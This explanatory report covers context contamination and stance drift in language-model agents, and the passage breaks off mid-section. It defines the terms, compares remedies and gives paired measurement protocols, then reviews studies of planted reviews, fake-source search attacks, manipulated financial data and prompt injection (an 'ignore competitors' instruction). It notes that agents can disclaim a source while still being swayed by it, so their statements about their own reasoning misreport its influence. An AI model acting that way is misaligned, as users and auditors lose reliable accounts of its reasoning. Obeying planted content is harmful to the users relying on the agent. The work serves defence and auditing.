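# Context contamination and stance drift in language-model agents

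## What context contamination is, and the two ways to deal with it

A language model produces each answer from its context, which consists of its instructions, the conversation so far, the results its tools have returned, and its own earlier messages. Context contamination occurs when text in the context that should not bear on the task influences the model's output. The problem is most pressing for agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop, because they collect much of their context themselves from web pages and documents that nobody has vetted.

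Suppose a city official asks such an agent to compare two ways of reducing traffic, a congestion charge and a larger bus fleet, and to rate each from 0 to 100. The agent searches the web and finds a campaign group's page that mostly ridicules the charge and gives few figures. The agent writes that the page is partisan and that it will disregard it. It then reads four more sources and rates the charge at 54. Neither the agent's statement nor the rating is enough to show that the page had no effect.

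The agent's assurance would not show whether the page changed its rating, because the model wrote it with the page in its context and before it had given a rating. The rating of 54 would not show this either, since it looks equally reasonable whether the agent would otherwise have given 54 or 61. We would need to compare it with the rating the same agent would have given if the page had never turned up, and the single run doesn't include that rating.

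The words "should not" need explaining, because a changed answer is not in itself an error. If the campaign page had contained a sound estimate of costs, the official would presumably want the rating to change. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, a position paper on agents and untrustworthy documents, calls persuadability "a feature, not a bug". Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, give a case where it is easier to tell what should affect the answer. A user wants the cheapest hotel with free cancellation within ten minutes' walk of a station, and the assistant finds a review praising the lobby of a hotel that does not offer free cancellation. The review is relevant to the hotel but should not affect the choice, because the user's own criteria determine what may count. The traffic question has no such criteria, so somebody has to decide beforehand which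 material may legitimately change the rating. Until they do, it is unclear what would count as contamination.

### How an agent's context fills up

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, often called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before a final message ends the turn. When the user writes again, the new prompt also includes the earlier messages and tool calls. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents by the same loop and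 reports that the field is converging on it.

Bolin points out that each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one, which lets the server reuse earlier computation. In the traffic example, this means that the disclaimer doesn't remove the campaign page from the context. When the model produces its rating, the prompt still contains the official's request, the search call, the campaign page, the sentence disowning the page, and the four other sources.

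Harnesses sometimes remove material from the context. Codex replaces a conversation with a condensed version once it passes a set length, and Anthropic describes clearing old tool results from the history. Both steps can leave behind text derived from what they removed. A summary that a model writes with the campaign page in context is derived text, and so is any rationale, plan or memory entry it writes after reading the page. Each of these can preserve the page's slant after the page itself is gone.

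"Context" here means what the model receives when it produces its next output, which is also how Anthropic uses the word. *Context Engineering 2.0* (Hua, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines it much more broadly, as any information that characterises the people, programs and surroundings relevant to an interaction, including memory modules and the state of the user's terminal. That definition may well suit interface design, but the narrow one is more useful for discussing contamination, because a page saved on disk cannot influence an output until some step loads it, or something derived from it, into the prompt.

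The model computes each output from the whole of this text. The harness labels every item with a role, and in Codex the roles rank from system through developer and user down to assistant. Developers train models to give higher roles precedence, but the labels are part of the same sequence as everything else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), states that there is no distinction inside the model between data and instructions, and that the model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word). The model can use any token in the context to calculate the next one, and it computes how much weight to give each. Whether a particular page affects a particular rating therefore has to be tested.

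### Exposure, refusal, detection and drift

A model is exposed to a text when that text is in its context, whether or not the model accepts its claims. A complete log of the prompts is enough to establish exposure. Zheng and colleagues use "passive exposure" for cases where the added content comes with no instruction to endorse it, as with the campaign page.

In a refusal, the model says it will not follow, repeat or use the content. (Elsewhere in AI safety, "refusal" usually means turning down a user's harmful request.) In a detection, the model or a separate classifier labels the content as manipulative, untrusted or irrelevant. The traffic agent did both in one sentence, but an agent may well call a page slanted and still use it.

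Stance is the position that a model expresses on a question, measured as a rating, a choice rate or a probability. It does not imply inner conviction. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure what a model answers when asked its view and which action it takes when each available action implies a view. They leave the model's internal representations to later work. The two measures can differ. For example, an agent could keep its stated rating of the congestion charge steady but put the money into buses when drafting a budget.

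Stance drift is the difference between the stance measured with exposure and the stance measured without it. The run without the content is the matched baseline, and it must use the same task, model and wording. Geng and colleagues write the shift as a change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where x is the question, y the answer, c the accumulated context, and ∅ its absence. The comparison is between two probability distributions because models usually sample their output, so two identical runs can end in different ratings without any contamination. If the traffic agent averages 61 over many runs without the page and 54 over many runs with it, its stance has drifted by 7 points on the rating scale. Drift in a percentage, such as the share of runs that favour the charge, is measured in percentage points (pp).

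A single page and a single model call can cause drift, so the word is slightly misleading in suggesting slow movement over a long conversation. The definition covers movement in either direction. An agent that overcompensates for the page's attack on the congestion charge, and rates the charge at 68 as a result, has also drifted.

Refusal, detection and drift can occur in any combination. The table gives all eight for the traffic agent.

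| Refused? | Detected? | Rating matches the baseline | Rating drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent calls the page partisan, sets it aside, and rates as it would have done anyway | The transcript contains the same words, but the rating has moved |
| Yes | No | The agent leaves the page out because the official asked for government sources only, and the rating stays put | The agent leaves the page out of its citations, but the rating has moved |
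| No | Yes | The agent notes the slant, repeats one of the page's claims, and rates as before | The agent notes the slant, and the page's argument shifts the rating all the same |
| No | No | The page passes without comment and changes nothing | The page passes without comment and the rating moves |

Anyone with the transcript can fill in the first two columns. Choosing between the last two also requires the baseline runs. That choice describes the agent's behaviour over many runs, since a single rating of 54 doesn't by itself belong in any column. The bottom right-hand cell is the difficult case for an auditor, because nothing in the transcript gives a reader reason to look further.

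In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), most models almost never mentioned manipulation in their reasoning, though they could recognise the planted concept as fake when asked directly. A report that a model "detected" content should therefore state whether the model flagged it unprompted during the task or in reply to a question afterwards.

### Two remedies

Exclusion means building the context so that neither the content nor anything derived from it is present when the model makes the judgement. In the traffic example, one model call might gather sources, while a separate call, which never receives the campaign page, produces the ratings. Zheng and colleagues propose, but have not tested, an arrangement of this kind that extracts the facts relevant to the user's criteria, records their sources, and passes only those facts to a final decision in a fresh context. An output cannot depend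 on text that reached none of its inputs, but derived text is difficult to exclude. Anthropic describes sub-agents that each work in a clean context window and return a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, to a lead agent. This keeps the raw page away from the lead agent, but it is not exclusion if the sub-agent read the page before writing the summary, because the summary may have inherited the page's slant.

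Instruction-level mitigation leaves the content in the context and tells the model to ignore it, discount it or examine it critically. The instruction can go in the system message before the agent fetches anything, or arrive with the suspect page as a warning about its source. Zheng and colleagues try a prompt asking for critical evaluation and a reminder to be objective. Schlichtkrull would go further and have the agent check claims against outside evidence and look into who is making them, so that it has grounds for discounting a page. This remedy appeals to developers because it requires no change to the workflow and the agent can still consult a source that is partly useful. But it relies on the model to be selective about text that remains among its inputs, and a promise to comply is again only a refusal in the sense defined above.

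A detector can serve either remedy. Some systems place a classifier between the agent and the outside world, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls "AI firewalling". Blocking the campaign page before it enters the prompt is exclusion, while letting it through with a warning attached is instruction-level mitigation, even though the classifier applies the same label in both cases.

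### Three neighbouring subjects with similar names

"Contamination" in machine learning more often refers to test questions leaking into training data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, defines data contamination as the inadvertent inclusion of benchmark samples in the pre-training corpus. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports base models that reproduce complete test questions and reference answers absent from their input. Leaked test questions act through the model's weights, so rearranging the context cannot remove them, whereas the campaign page acts through the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026) uses the word as this report does, and measures the effect of priming text against an empty baseline.

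Prompt injection is closer to context contamination, and confusing the two does more harm. OpenAI defines prompt injection as placing instructions in external content to make a model do something its user did not ask for, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* adds that the instructions come from a third party. The attack succeeds when the agent carries out those instructions. An agent can also be swayed without a command, as in a pair of examples from Schlichtkrull. Two web pages each offer airline tickets for £100. One includes an instruction to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other includes a promise to refund 90 per cent of the price after three days. A filter that looks for hidden commands can detect only the first page, but if the promise is false, the second may bring the seller the same sale.

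Schlichtkrull's seller is an attacker with a purpose, but contamination can happen without either. The campaign group may never have thought about agents, and the hotel review may be sincere. Zheng and colleagues observe that in such cases a model can keep to the user's task and answer format while the passage changes which answer it favours, and that there is no rival instruction to reject. *Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) goes further and considers persuasion unrelated to the later task. In the paper's illustration, an agent adopts a view about online privacy and then researches treatments for type 2 diabetes from a narrower set of sources.

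The boundary between commanding and persuading is not sharp. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and one message can both order and persuade. But the two require different checks, because an agent that obeys an injected command tends to leave an action in the log that the user never requested. An agent persuaded by a page still does what the user requested, and the only trace may be a number that would otherwise have been higher or lower. So an agent with a good record against prompt injection may still give contaminated ratings.

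The phrase "stance drift" has a second meaning. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, study how a person's position changes when language models both write and read a message. One model call writes an argument from a stance that the sender specifies, on a five-point scale from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". A second call, which has no access to the first call's context, reads the argument and extracts the stance. Any difference between the specified and extracted stances counts as drift, as when "Agree" on the proposition that the use of AI should be abandoned comes out as "Disagree". Drift in this sense is a change in the sender's stance, measured against the position the sender specified. Nobody has specified a correct rating for the traffic agent, so its drift has to be measured against a run of the same task without the page.

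## How to measure a small shift in stance

A 7-point gap between one run of the traffic agent with the campaign page and one run without it could be chance. To separate drift from ordinary variation, an auditor has to repeat the comparison over many questions and runs, and keep the page as the only systematic difference between the runs. Most of the steps below appear in published experiments, but no experiment described here uses all of them.

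### A paired protocol

The auditor first chooses a set of questions and records which answer the page favours for each. A shift towards that answer counts as positive. Otherwise, a page that lowers the agent's rating of one policy and raises its rating of another could appear to have no effect, because the two shifts would cancel out in the average.

Fixing the questions in advance also stops the auditor from selecting those that happened to move. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, studies changes in behaviour caused mainly by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Kaplan first tried seven kinds of behaviour, picked the two with the clearest shifts, and wrote new questions for them. On the new questions, one shift fell from about 18 to 12 percentage points. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher picks a measure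 because it gave a large result.

The matched baseline should share more with the exposed runs than the task, model and wording. Both should be run in the same session, because Kaplan found that an unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 pp between server instances. Whether the model reasons before answering can matter far more. One of Kaplan's fine-tuned models scored within about 1 pp of its reference with reasoning on, and 30 pp below it with reasoning off. That drift came from training, and reasoning may not mask the effect of a web page in the same way, but a test with reasoning on is still evidence about that setting only.

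If the agent searches the web, the auditor must also decide whether to replay the same search results in both conditions. Replaying them isolates the page's effect on the final judgement. But a page can also change what the agent looks up next, as in the diabetes example from Jeong and colleagues. The auditor can detect that effect only by letting the agent search freely.

The exposed runs add the page as the agent would normally receive it, usually as one tool result among several. If the auditor also wants to test a reminder to be objective, they need a baseline with the reminder but without the page, since the reminder alone may change the ratings.

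A difference between exposed and baseline runs could come from the page's slant or just from the extra text in the prompt. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed 10,000 tokens of made-up words before test questions and found that this changed how often models answered particular questions correctly. The effect persisted with random web pages on the one model tested with them. The auditor therefore needs a condition with off-topic text of the same length in the same position.

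Another condition uses neutral text on the same topic, such as an encyclopaedia entry on congestion charges, because raising a subject may itself change an answer. Kaplan used a similar control. Before each test question, the model received 100 earlier medical exchanges, which contained harmful advice in one condition and correct advice in another. Without any examples, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested for at most 15 per cent of questions. The figure rose to 39 per cent with correct examples and 75 per cent with harmful ones. If Kaplan had compared the harmful examples only with no examples, the whole rise would have looked like an effect of the harmful advice.

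Last, the auditor adds a mirrored text, which argues for the opposite side in the same tone and at the same length. Suppose the campaign page lowers the charge's rating by 0.4 points on a 7-point scale, and a mirrored page that ridicules the buses raises it by 0.2. Half the difference between the two shifts, 0.3 points, is the shift towards whichever side the text takes. Their average, −0.1, is the shift that both texts produce, perhaps because any argument over the charge makes the agent more cautious about it. This calculation assumes that the two texts are equally persuasive, which the auditor can approximate by swapping the policies' names and adjusting the figures, but can't guarantee.

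Each question should appear in several wordings. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), changing a question's vocabulary without changing its meaning lowered accuracy on a standard knowledge test by an average of 7.72 percentage points across 23 models, while changing its sentence structure lowered accuracy by 1.64 points. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested something closer to stance by having a model compare pairs of countries on various traits. Rewording significantly moved 8.9 per cent of the resulting rankings, while changing the deployment context moved 35.6 per cent. The experiment also combined answers from both orders of the two options, so that a tendency to pick the first option would not be mistaken for a preference. Every condition should use each wording and each order equally often.

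The auditor then samples every version several times and runs the whole baseline twice. Comparing the two baseline runs should show no drift. If such comparisons regularly show drift, the procedure is flawed. Kaplan ran this null test on 40 model configurations for one set of questions. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40, which is what chance predicts.

Answers to the same question tend to resemble one another, so ten answers to one question reveal less about the page's general effect than single answers to ten questions. In Kaplan's data, the correlation among paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. The auditor therefore averages within each question before averaging across questions:

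d_i = ȳ_i(c) − ȳ_i(∅)

D = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_N) / N

ȳ_i(c) is the mean score on question i, over all wordings, answer orders and repeats, with the text c in the context, and ȳ_i(∅) is the same mean without it. The drift D is the mean of the differences ȳ_i(c) − ȳ_i(∅) over the N questions. Its standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √N. Using a neutral text instead of ∅ separates the effect of the slant in c from the effect of adding any text.

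### Ratings, choices and probabilities

The score can be a rating, a choice or a probability, and each can miss a shift that another would catch.

A rating is a number, say from 1 to 7, given by the agent itself or by a second model that reads the agent's answer. Ratings can show that a preference has weakened even when the preferred option stays the same. But a model may use only a few of the available numbers, and one that already answers 7 can't go higher. Kaplan used a judge model to rate replies from 1 to 7 and a classifier to label each reply as aligned or not. The finer scale added little, partly because 97 per cent of the reference model's replies already scored 7. A graded score therefore improves on a yes/no label only if the baseline answers leave room for the score to change.

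A choice rate is the share of runs in which the agent picks one option, such as funding the charge rather than the buses. This is closer to what an agent does in use. But a choice doesn't record how strong the preference is, so if the agent picks the charge in every run, with and without the page, the rate can't show whether the preference weakened. Choice rates are also noisy. If the true rate is 50 per cent, a rate estimated from 20 runs of one question has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

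With some models the auditor can read the probability of each answer label directly, such as the probability that the next token is "A" rather than "B". Zhang and colleagues do this for multiple-choice questions on models they run locally, using a fixed answer template. Reading the probabilities removes sampling noise and can reveal a shift even when the sampled choices would nearly always be the same. Converting probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), helps when they are close to 0 or 1. A fall from 98 to 95 per cent changes the log-odds by 0.95, while a fall from 50 to 47 per cent changes them by only 0.12. However, many commercial services don't provide these probabilities. The probabilities also describe an immediate answer, and an agent that first reasons or drafts a comparison of the two policies may choose differently.

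The invented figures below show how one shift, on a single question about the congestion charge, might appear on each measure.

| Measure | Without the page | With the page | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of the charge, 1 to 7 | 5.1 | 4.7 | −0.4 |
| Runs that choose the charge over the buses | 85% | 75% | −10 pp |
| Probability of the label for the charge | 0.83 | 0.74 | −9 pp |
| Does the final report adopt the page's claim that the charge is a mistake? | No | No | None |

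The yes/no score in the last row changes only when an answer switches between rejecting the claim and adopting it. The agent could become noticeably less favourable to the charge without changing the score.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, scored the same answers both ways. They ran 13 models on 44 queries about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the ten search results with invented pages promoting a product or service. A judge model first decided whether the final answer recommended that product or service. On this yes/no score, attacks succeeded in 13.4 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

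The judge also gave each answer an output shift score from 0 to 1, with five described levels, for how far it had moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues subtracted the score of a clean run of the same model on the same query. Clean answers averaged 0.106, mostly from queries where the reference answer was more conservative than current medical guidelines. Without the subtraction, this difference would have been attributed to the attack.

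Most attacks that failed on the yes/no score left the answer roughly where it was, and the average shift across all of them was only +0.014. But some answers moved by at least 0.3, which Chen and colleagues call silent shifts. These were most common in a compound attack that combined an official-looking source, a review citing it and a forum post citing both. Of the 359 failed attacks of this type, 54 (15.0 per cent) produced a silent shift. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never recommended the target, had 8 silent shifts in 264 attacked cases.

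Some of these shifts are probably noise, since each attacked answer was compared with only one clean run. When attacks that hid text in a page's code or altered its search snippet failed, the stance moved slightly away from the target on average, yet 2.5 to 2.7 per cent of these cases still counted as silent shifts. If that is roughly what chance produces, most of the 15.0 per cent in the compound attack is real. But a few failed attacks had shifts above 0.9, nearly the full scale, which suggests that the judge's two verdicts on an answer sometimes conflicted. Repeated clean runs would show how many of the silent shifts are real.

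### When the average stays level

A graded score can also miss drift if it measures the wrong property. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) replayed financial-advice conversations with seven models as the adviser. Each model advised 10 users over 23 steps, once with accurate market data and once with manipulated data. The deliberately extreme manipulation reversed the risk scores so that speculative stocks looked safe, changed the volatility and return figures to match, planted misleading headlines, and added a high-risk fund displayed as low-risk.

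The usual quality score for stock recommendations measures how closely a ranked list agrees with an expert ranking. Under manipulation, this score stayed at 0.99 to 1.25 times its clean value, while the share of turns with at least one stock above the user's risk limit rose from 46 to 78 per cent across the models in clean sessions to 65 to 93 per cent. Wu and colleagues call this pattern "evaluation blindness". It arose because the expert grades were the same for every user, so replacing Verizon with Amazon in a cautious investor's list barely lowered the score. When they gave no credit for stocks above the user's limit, the score fell to between 0.51 and 0.74 of its clean value. *Sell Me This Stock*, which appears to describe a later version of the experiment with eight models, reports unsuitable recommendations in 65 to 99 per cent of turns, again with nearly unchanged quality scores.

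Measuring the effect of the manipulation here requires the clean rates as well as the manipulated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made unsuitable recommendations in 93 per cent of turns with manipulated data and 78 per cent with clean data, so the manipulation added about 14 percentage points. The clean rate was high partly because the list contained only ten stocks and many were too risky for cautious users. An auditor who saw only the 93 per cent figure might blame the manipulated data for all the unsuitable recommendations.

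Wu and colleagues also measured drift as a distance between the clean and manipulated recommendation lists, from 0 for identical lists to 1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the full manipulation gave 0.384, and misleading headlines alone gave 0.176. They describe the headline effect as significant (p = 0.001). But two clean sessions with the same model differed by 0.174, so nearly all of the headline effect could be ordinary variation. Suitability violations also barely changed, occurring in 78.7 per cent of turns with the headlines and 78.3 per cent without. If the p-value comes from a test against zero, as in the paper's main tests of drift, it doesn't rule out ordinary variation, because a distance can't be negative and any variation between runs pushes its average above zero. Setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to zero would not have removed the problem, since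 clean sessions still differed by 0.155 at that setting.

A signed average has the opposite problem, because movements in different directions cancel. To measure how much they can cancel, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on four sets of questions, up to 500 from each, with ten blocks of made-up words. They collected 20 answers to each question without the words and 20 with them. On one multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy changed by 0.0 percentage points (pp), but its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of 4.3 pp, ignoring direction, and the worst-affected tenth of questions lost 19.7 pp. Across all the models and tests, the average change per question reached 13.6 pp and the loss in the worst tenth reached 53.2 pp.

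An average that ignores direction is positive even when the added text does nothing, for the same reason that the distance between recommendation lists is. The worst tenth of questions will also look bad by chance, because the auditor selects them for their bad results. To correct for both, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew mock "with words" and "without words" groups from the same baseline answers, calculated how much change appeared, and subtracted the average change from the observed figures to get the numbers above.

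These experiments measured accuracy on factual and technical questions, so they don't show that opinions are equally unstable. But the same cancellation could occur with stance. If the campaign page shifts some of the agent's ratings towards its side and makes it overcorrect on others, D could be close to zero even though individual recommendations, which an official might rely on, change a good deal.

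It would also be hard to predict which questions to watch. The changes on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between models on two of the tests, so a list of questions that changed in one model would be little use for another. Questions on which a model was uncertain tended to change somewhat more (a rank correlation of 0.21 in the more careful analysis), but uncertainty was almost no help in predicting the direction of the change. The auditor therefore has to report the spread of the d_i for the model under test as well as their mean.

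### How much drift a null result can hide

Suppose an auditor has the traffic agent answer 40 policy questions on a 7-point scale, ten times each with the page and ten times without. The ratings move towards the page's side by 0.3 points on average, and the standard deviation of the 40 question-level differences is 0.8. The standard error is 0.8 / √40, or about 0.13, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.55. So the page probably had an effect, but its size could be anywhere from barely visible to about half a point.

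Averaging within questions first widens this interval. Suppose single answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. An auditor who treated the 400 pairs of answers as independent would get a standard error of about 0.08 and an interval from 0.15 to 0.45. That interval would be too narrow for a claim about transport questions in general, because the pairs come from only 40 questions.

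If the average shift had been 0.2 points, the interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.45, and the auditor would report "no significant drift". Yet the data would be compatible with a drift of almost half a point. With 40 questions and this much variation, the auditor would miss a true drift of 0.2 points about two times in three.

To show that drift is small, the auditor needs an equivalence test. Before seeing any results, the auditor chooses the largest drift that would not matter, say 0.1 points. The auditor then tests two hypotheses, that the drift is at least 0.1 and that it is at most −0.1. If the auditor can reject both at the 5% level, they can claim that the drift lies between those limits. This is equivalent to requiring the 90% confidence interval to fit inside the limits. With 40 questions, that interval extends about 0.21 points on either side of the estimate, so even an observed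 drift of zero could not establish the claim.

The number of questions needed for an 80 per cent chance of success, if the true drift is zero, is approximately:

N = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.8² / 0.1² ≈ 550

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. The 1.282 comes from allowing each test to fail 10% of the time, so that both succeed in 80% of studies. On the assumptions above, randomness in single answers contributes 0.2 to the variance of 0.64, so even unlimited sampling of each question would leave a requirement of about 380 questions. Doubling the tolerated drift to 0.2 points would reduce the requirement to about 140 without any extra sampling.

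For each comparison, Kaplan reports the smallest drift that a test would detect 80 per cent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. When a test detects no drift, Kaplan also reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90 per cent interval. In the first invented example, these figures would be about 0.35 and ±0.51 points. Kaplan attributes only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability to the classifier that labelled the replies, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier would.

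The experiment with 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with reasoning switched on. One set of questions tested whether the model would decline opportunities to expand its own resources or role. Its score with the harmful examples was within 1 percentage point (pp) of its score with correct ones, and the equivalence bound was ±2.5 pp. This is good evidence against a large effect on this behaviour in this setting. A smaller set of questions tested whether the model refused harmful requests, but it could reliably detect only a drift of about 11 pp or more, so "no drift detected" on those questions is a much weaker finding.

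The drift score also did not reflect a change in how often the model answered. With harmful examples in the prompt, the model ran out of tokens before answering 55 of 790 test questions, compared with none when the examples were correct. If the model tends to run out of tokens on the questions where the examples affect it most, the answered questions will understate the drift. An auditor should therefore report the number of unanswered questions in each condition next to the drift score.

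## How far exposure alone moves a model

The measured effect of passive exposure ranges from nothing detectable to about 50 percentage points, depending on the model, the question and the kind of text. Most of the evidence comes from short tests in which a model reads a passage or a batch of posts and then picks an option. Few experiments follow an agent through a longer task, and their results are harder to interpret.

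### Reports of failure and success

Zheng and colleagues (September 2026) ran the broadest set of short tests. They began with 24 everyday choices in an organisation, each between a more cautious and a less cautious option. In one, an arts centre has a new folding sequence for eighty sets of greeting cards, and the model decides whether to try it on ten sets first or use it on all eighty.

Before the question, the model received a message telling it to read an external document, which was an invented report of 250 to 350 words about other organisations. In the greeting-card example, one version described industrial procedures that worked at first but later caused defects and rework, while the other described procedures that kept working. Both ended with the caveat that the observations did not establish conditions outside the sampled sector.

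Eight models answered each question 120 times with each report and 120 times without one, across six prompt formats and both orders of the options. The table shows how often they chose the less cautious option without a report, and the change in percentage points after each kind of report.

| Model | Less cautious choices, no report | After failures | After success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.9% | −0.1 | +19.0 |
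| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44.7% | −5.0 | +24.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.6% | −14.9 | +24.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.2% | −31.4 | +13.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.9% | −19.1 | +26.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | −49.9 | +17.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.7% | −36.0 | +36.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.8% | −40.1 | +42.0 |
| Mean | 43.4% | −24.6 | +25.3 |

After reading a report of success, every model chose the less cautious option more often than not. After reading a report of failures, every model preferred the cautious option, although seven of the eight already did so without a report. The largest change was in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which split its choices evenly without a report but took the less cautious option in only about 0.5 per cent of runs after reading about failures.

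Three of the sixteen effects have 95% intervals that include zero: failure reports on Gemma, failure reports on Mistral, and success reports on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The estimate for Gemma is near zero, but its interval runs from −8.9 to +10.0 pp, so the effect could still be moderate in either direction.

The three commercial models moved further on average than the five open-weight models. The failure reports shifted the commercial models by 42 percentage points and the open-weight models by 14, while the success reports shifted them by 32 and 22 points respectively. Stronger models therefore don't necessarily drift less. However, the commercial models answered with reasoning switched off, and Zheng and colleagues tested them only on this set of tasks.

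The size of the shift also depended on the prompt format. For the open-weight models, the average effect of the failure reports ranged from −8.5 to −24.4 percentage points across the six formats, which differed only in how they labelled the options and where they placed the instruction to answer with a letter.

There are two reasons not to treat the whole of these shifts as error. One is that the reports could count as weak evidence. If new procedures in many workshops failed only after sustained use, a careful manager might well test the folding sequence first. The other is that people seldom hand over a document for no reason, so the model may have taken the request to read it as a sign that it mattered. (Four of the five open-weight models kept the same pattern when the report arrived as a tool result instead.)

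A choice rate can also exaggerate a change in preference. If a model is evenly balanced between two options, a slight reason to prefer one could make it choose that option in nearly every run. GPT-5.6 Sol's shift of 50 percentage points could therefore reflect only a small change in how strongly it favours caution, and a rating scale might have shown that. An organisation that acts on the model's choices is still affected by the full shift.

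Letting a model reason first did not protect it. Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on one prompt format with its thinking mode on and off, comparing each mode with its own baseline. The success reports raised the share of less cautious choices by 31.3 pp without thinking and by 54.8 pp with it. The failure reports lowered that share by 24.4 pp without thinking and by 30.2 pp with it, a difference that chance could explain. The comparison covers a single model, and its result differs from those for some moral questions described below.

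### Tasks with one correct answer

Zheng and colleagues use a shopping task to avoid doubt about whether the added text is legitimate evidence. The model must pick the cheapest product that meets every listed requirement. In one of the 24 cases, the shopper needs a charger that delivers at least 65 watts. Charger A delivers 65 watts and costs A$49, while Charger B delivers 60 watts and costs A$44. Three short reviews then praise Charger B's packaging, labels and polite customer service, but Charger A is still the only correct choice.

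The five open-weight models gave the wrong product an average probability of 9.1 per cent without reviews. The reviews changed that probability as follows.

| The reviews | Change in probability of the wrong product | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| praise the wrong product | +19.2 pp | 16.4 to 22.3 |
| criticise the wrong product | +17.1 pp | 15.0 to 19.4 |
| praise the right product | +0.2 pp | −1.6 to 1.5 |
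| criticise the right product | +2.4 pp | 0.3 to 4.2 |

Critical reviews of the wrong product increased how often it was chosen almost as much as favourable reviews did. By the previous section's calculation for mirrored texts, reviews of this product produce a shift of about 18 pp whichever side they take, and a shift of only about 1 pp towards that side. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a hostile text will make its target less likely to be chosen.

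Reviews of the right product did not make the model choose it more often, although there was room for an increase, so the model does not simply favour whatever the context mentions. Added reviews of any product may make mistakes more likely, while the model also favours the product they name. These two effects would add up when the reviews name the wrong product and roughly cancel when they name the right one. Reviews of a third product could test this idea, but the experiment didn't include any.

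The models again differed widely. Praise of the wrong product raised its probability by 29.9 percentage points in Mistral Small and by 3.5 in Llama 3.3 70B. Llama had moved more than Mistral in the caution tasks, so how much a model moves on one kind of decision poorly predicts how much it will move on another.

In the last set of tasks, which concerns facts, the same five models accepted or rejected nine false statements about wind energy after reading passages about everyday activities in other fields. Their average probability of accepting a false statement rose from 13.7 to 28.2 per cent, with increases of about 4 to 27 percentage points for all nine statements. Acceptance of matching true statements hardly changed, from 88.6 to 88.8 per cent, though it had less room to rise.

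Zheng and colleagues describe the passages as giving no factual support to the statements, but their printed example makes this less clear. The false statement is that the oil in wind-turbine gearboxes has to be changed every 500 hours. The passage doesn't mention turbines, but it describes a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent and complete changes of lubricating fluid. If the other passages contain similar parallels, the experiment shows that models carry a claim over from one field to another by analogy, not that any unrelated text makes them more credulous. Repeating the experiment with passages that lack such parallels would show whether unrelated text has that effect.

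### Opinions, and who selects them

The traffic agent's campaign page is closer to an opinion than to a product review. For their remaining set of tasks, Zheng and colleagues used real Reddit comments of roughly 40 to 150 words on buying or renting a home, wind or nuclear power, and remote or office work. One commenter loves renting because somebody else rakes the leaves and repairs the washing machine. After reading a comment, the models chose between the two options for a fictional person whose circumstances the comment did not mention.

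Swapping a comment for one on the opposite side changed the average probability of a choice by 55.5 percentage points (pp) for housing, 39.9 pp for energy and 27.8 pp for work. These figures compare two conditions that each include a comment, so they are larger than the drift from either comment alone. Compared with no comment, a comment in favour of renting raised the probability of renting by 32.7 pp, and one in favour of office work raised the probability of office work by 7.8 pp.

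The opinions on housing and energy still moved the models when compared with neutral comments on the same topic. For work, a neutral comment alone raised the preference for remote work by 7.9 pp, and the two opinions had effects of 12.2 and 15.7 pp relative to that comment, but all three intervals include zero. Each topic had only five situations, so the work result is uncertain and does not show that the opinions had no effect.

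An agent that searches the web usually receives several items, chosen by a ranking system. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) tested what happens when each item is ordinary but the selection is one-sided. A model generated 100 short posts about remote work, spread evenly over five stances and four levels of heat. None contained an instruction.

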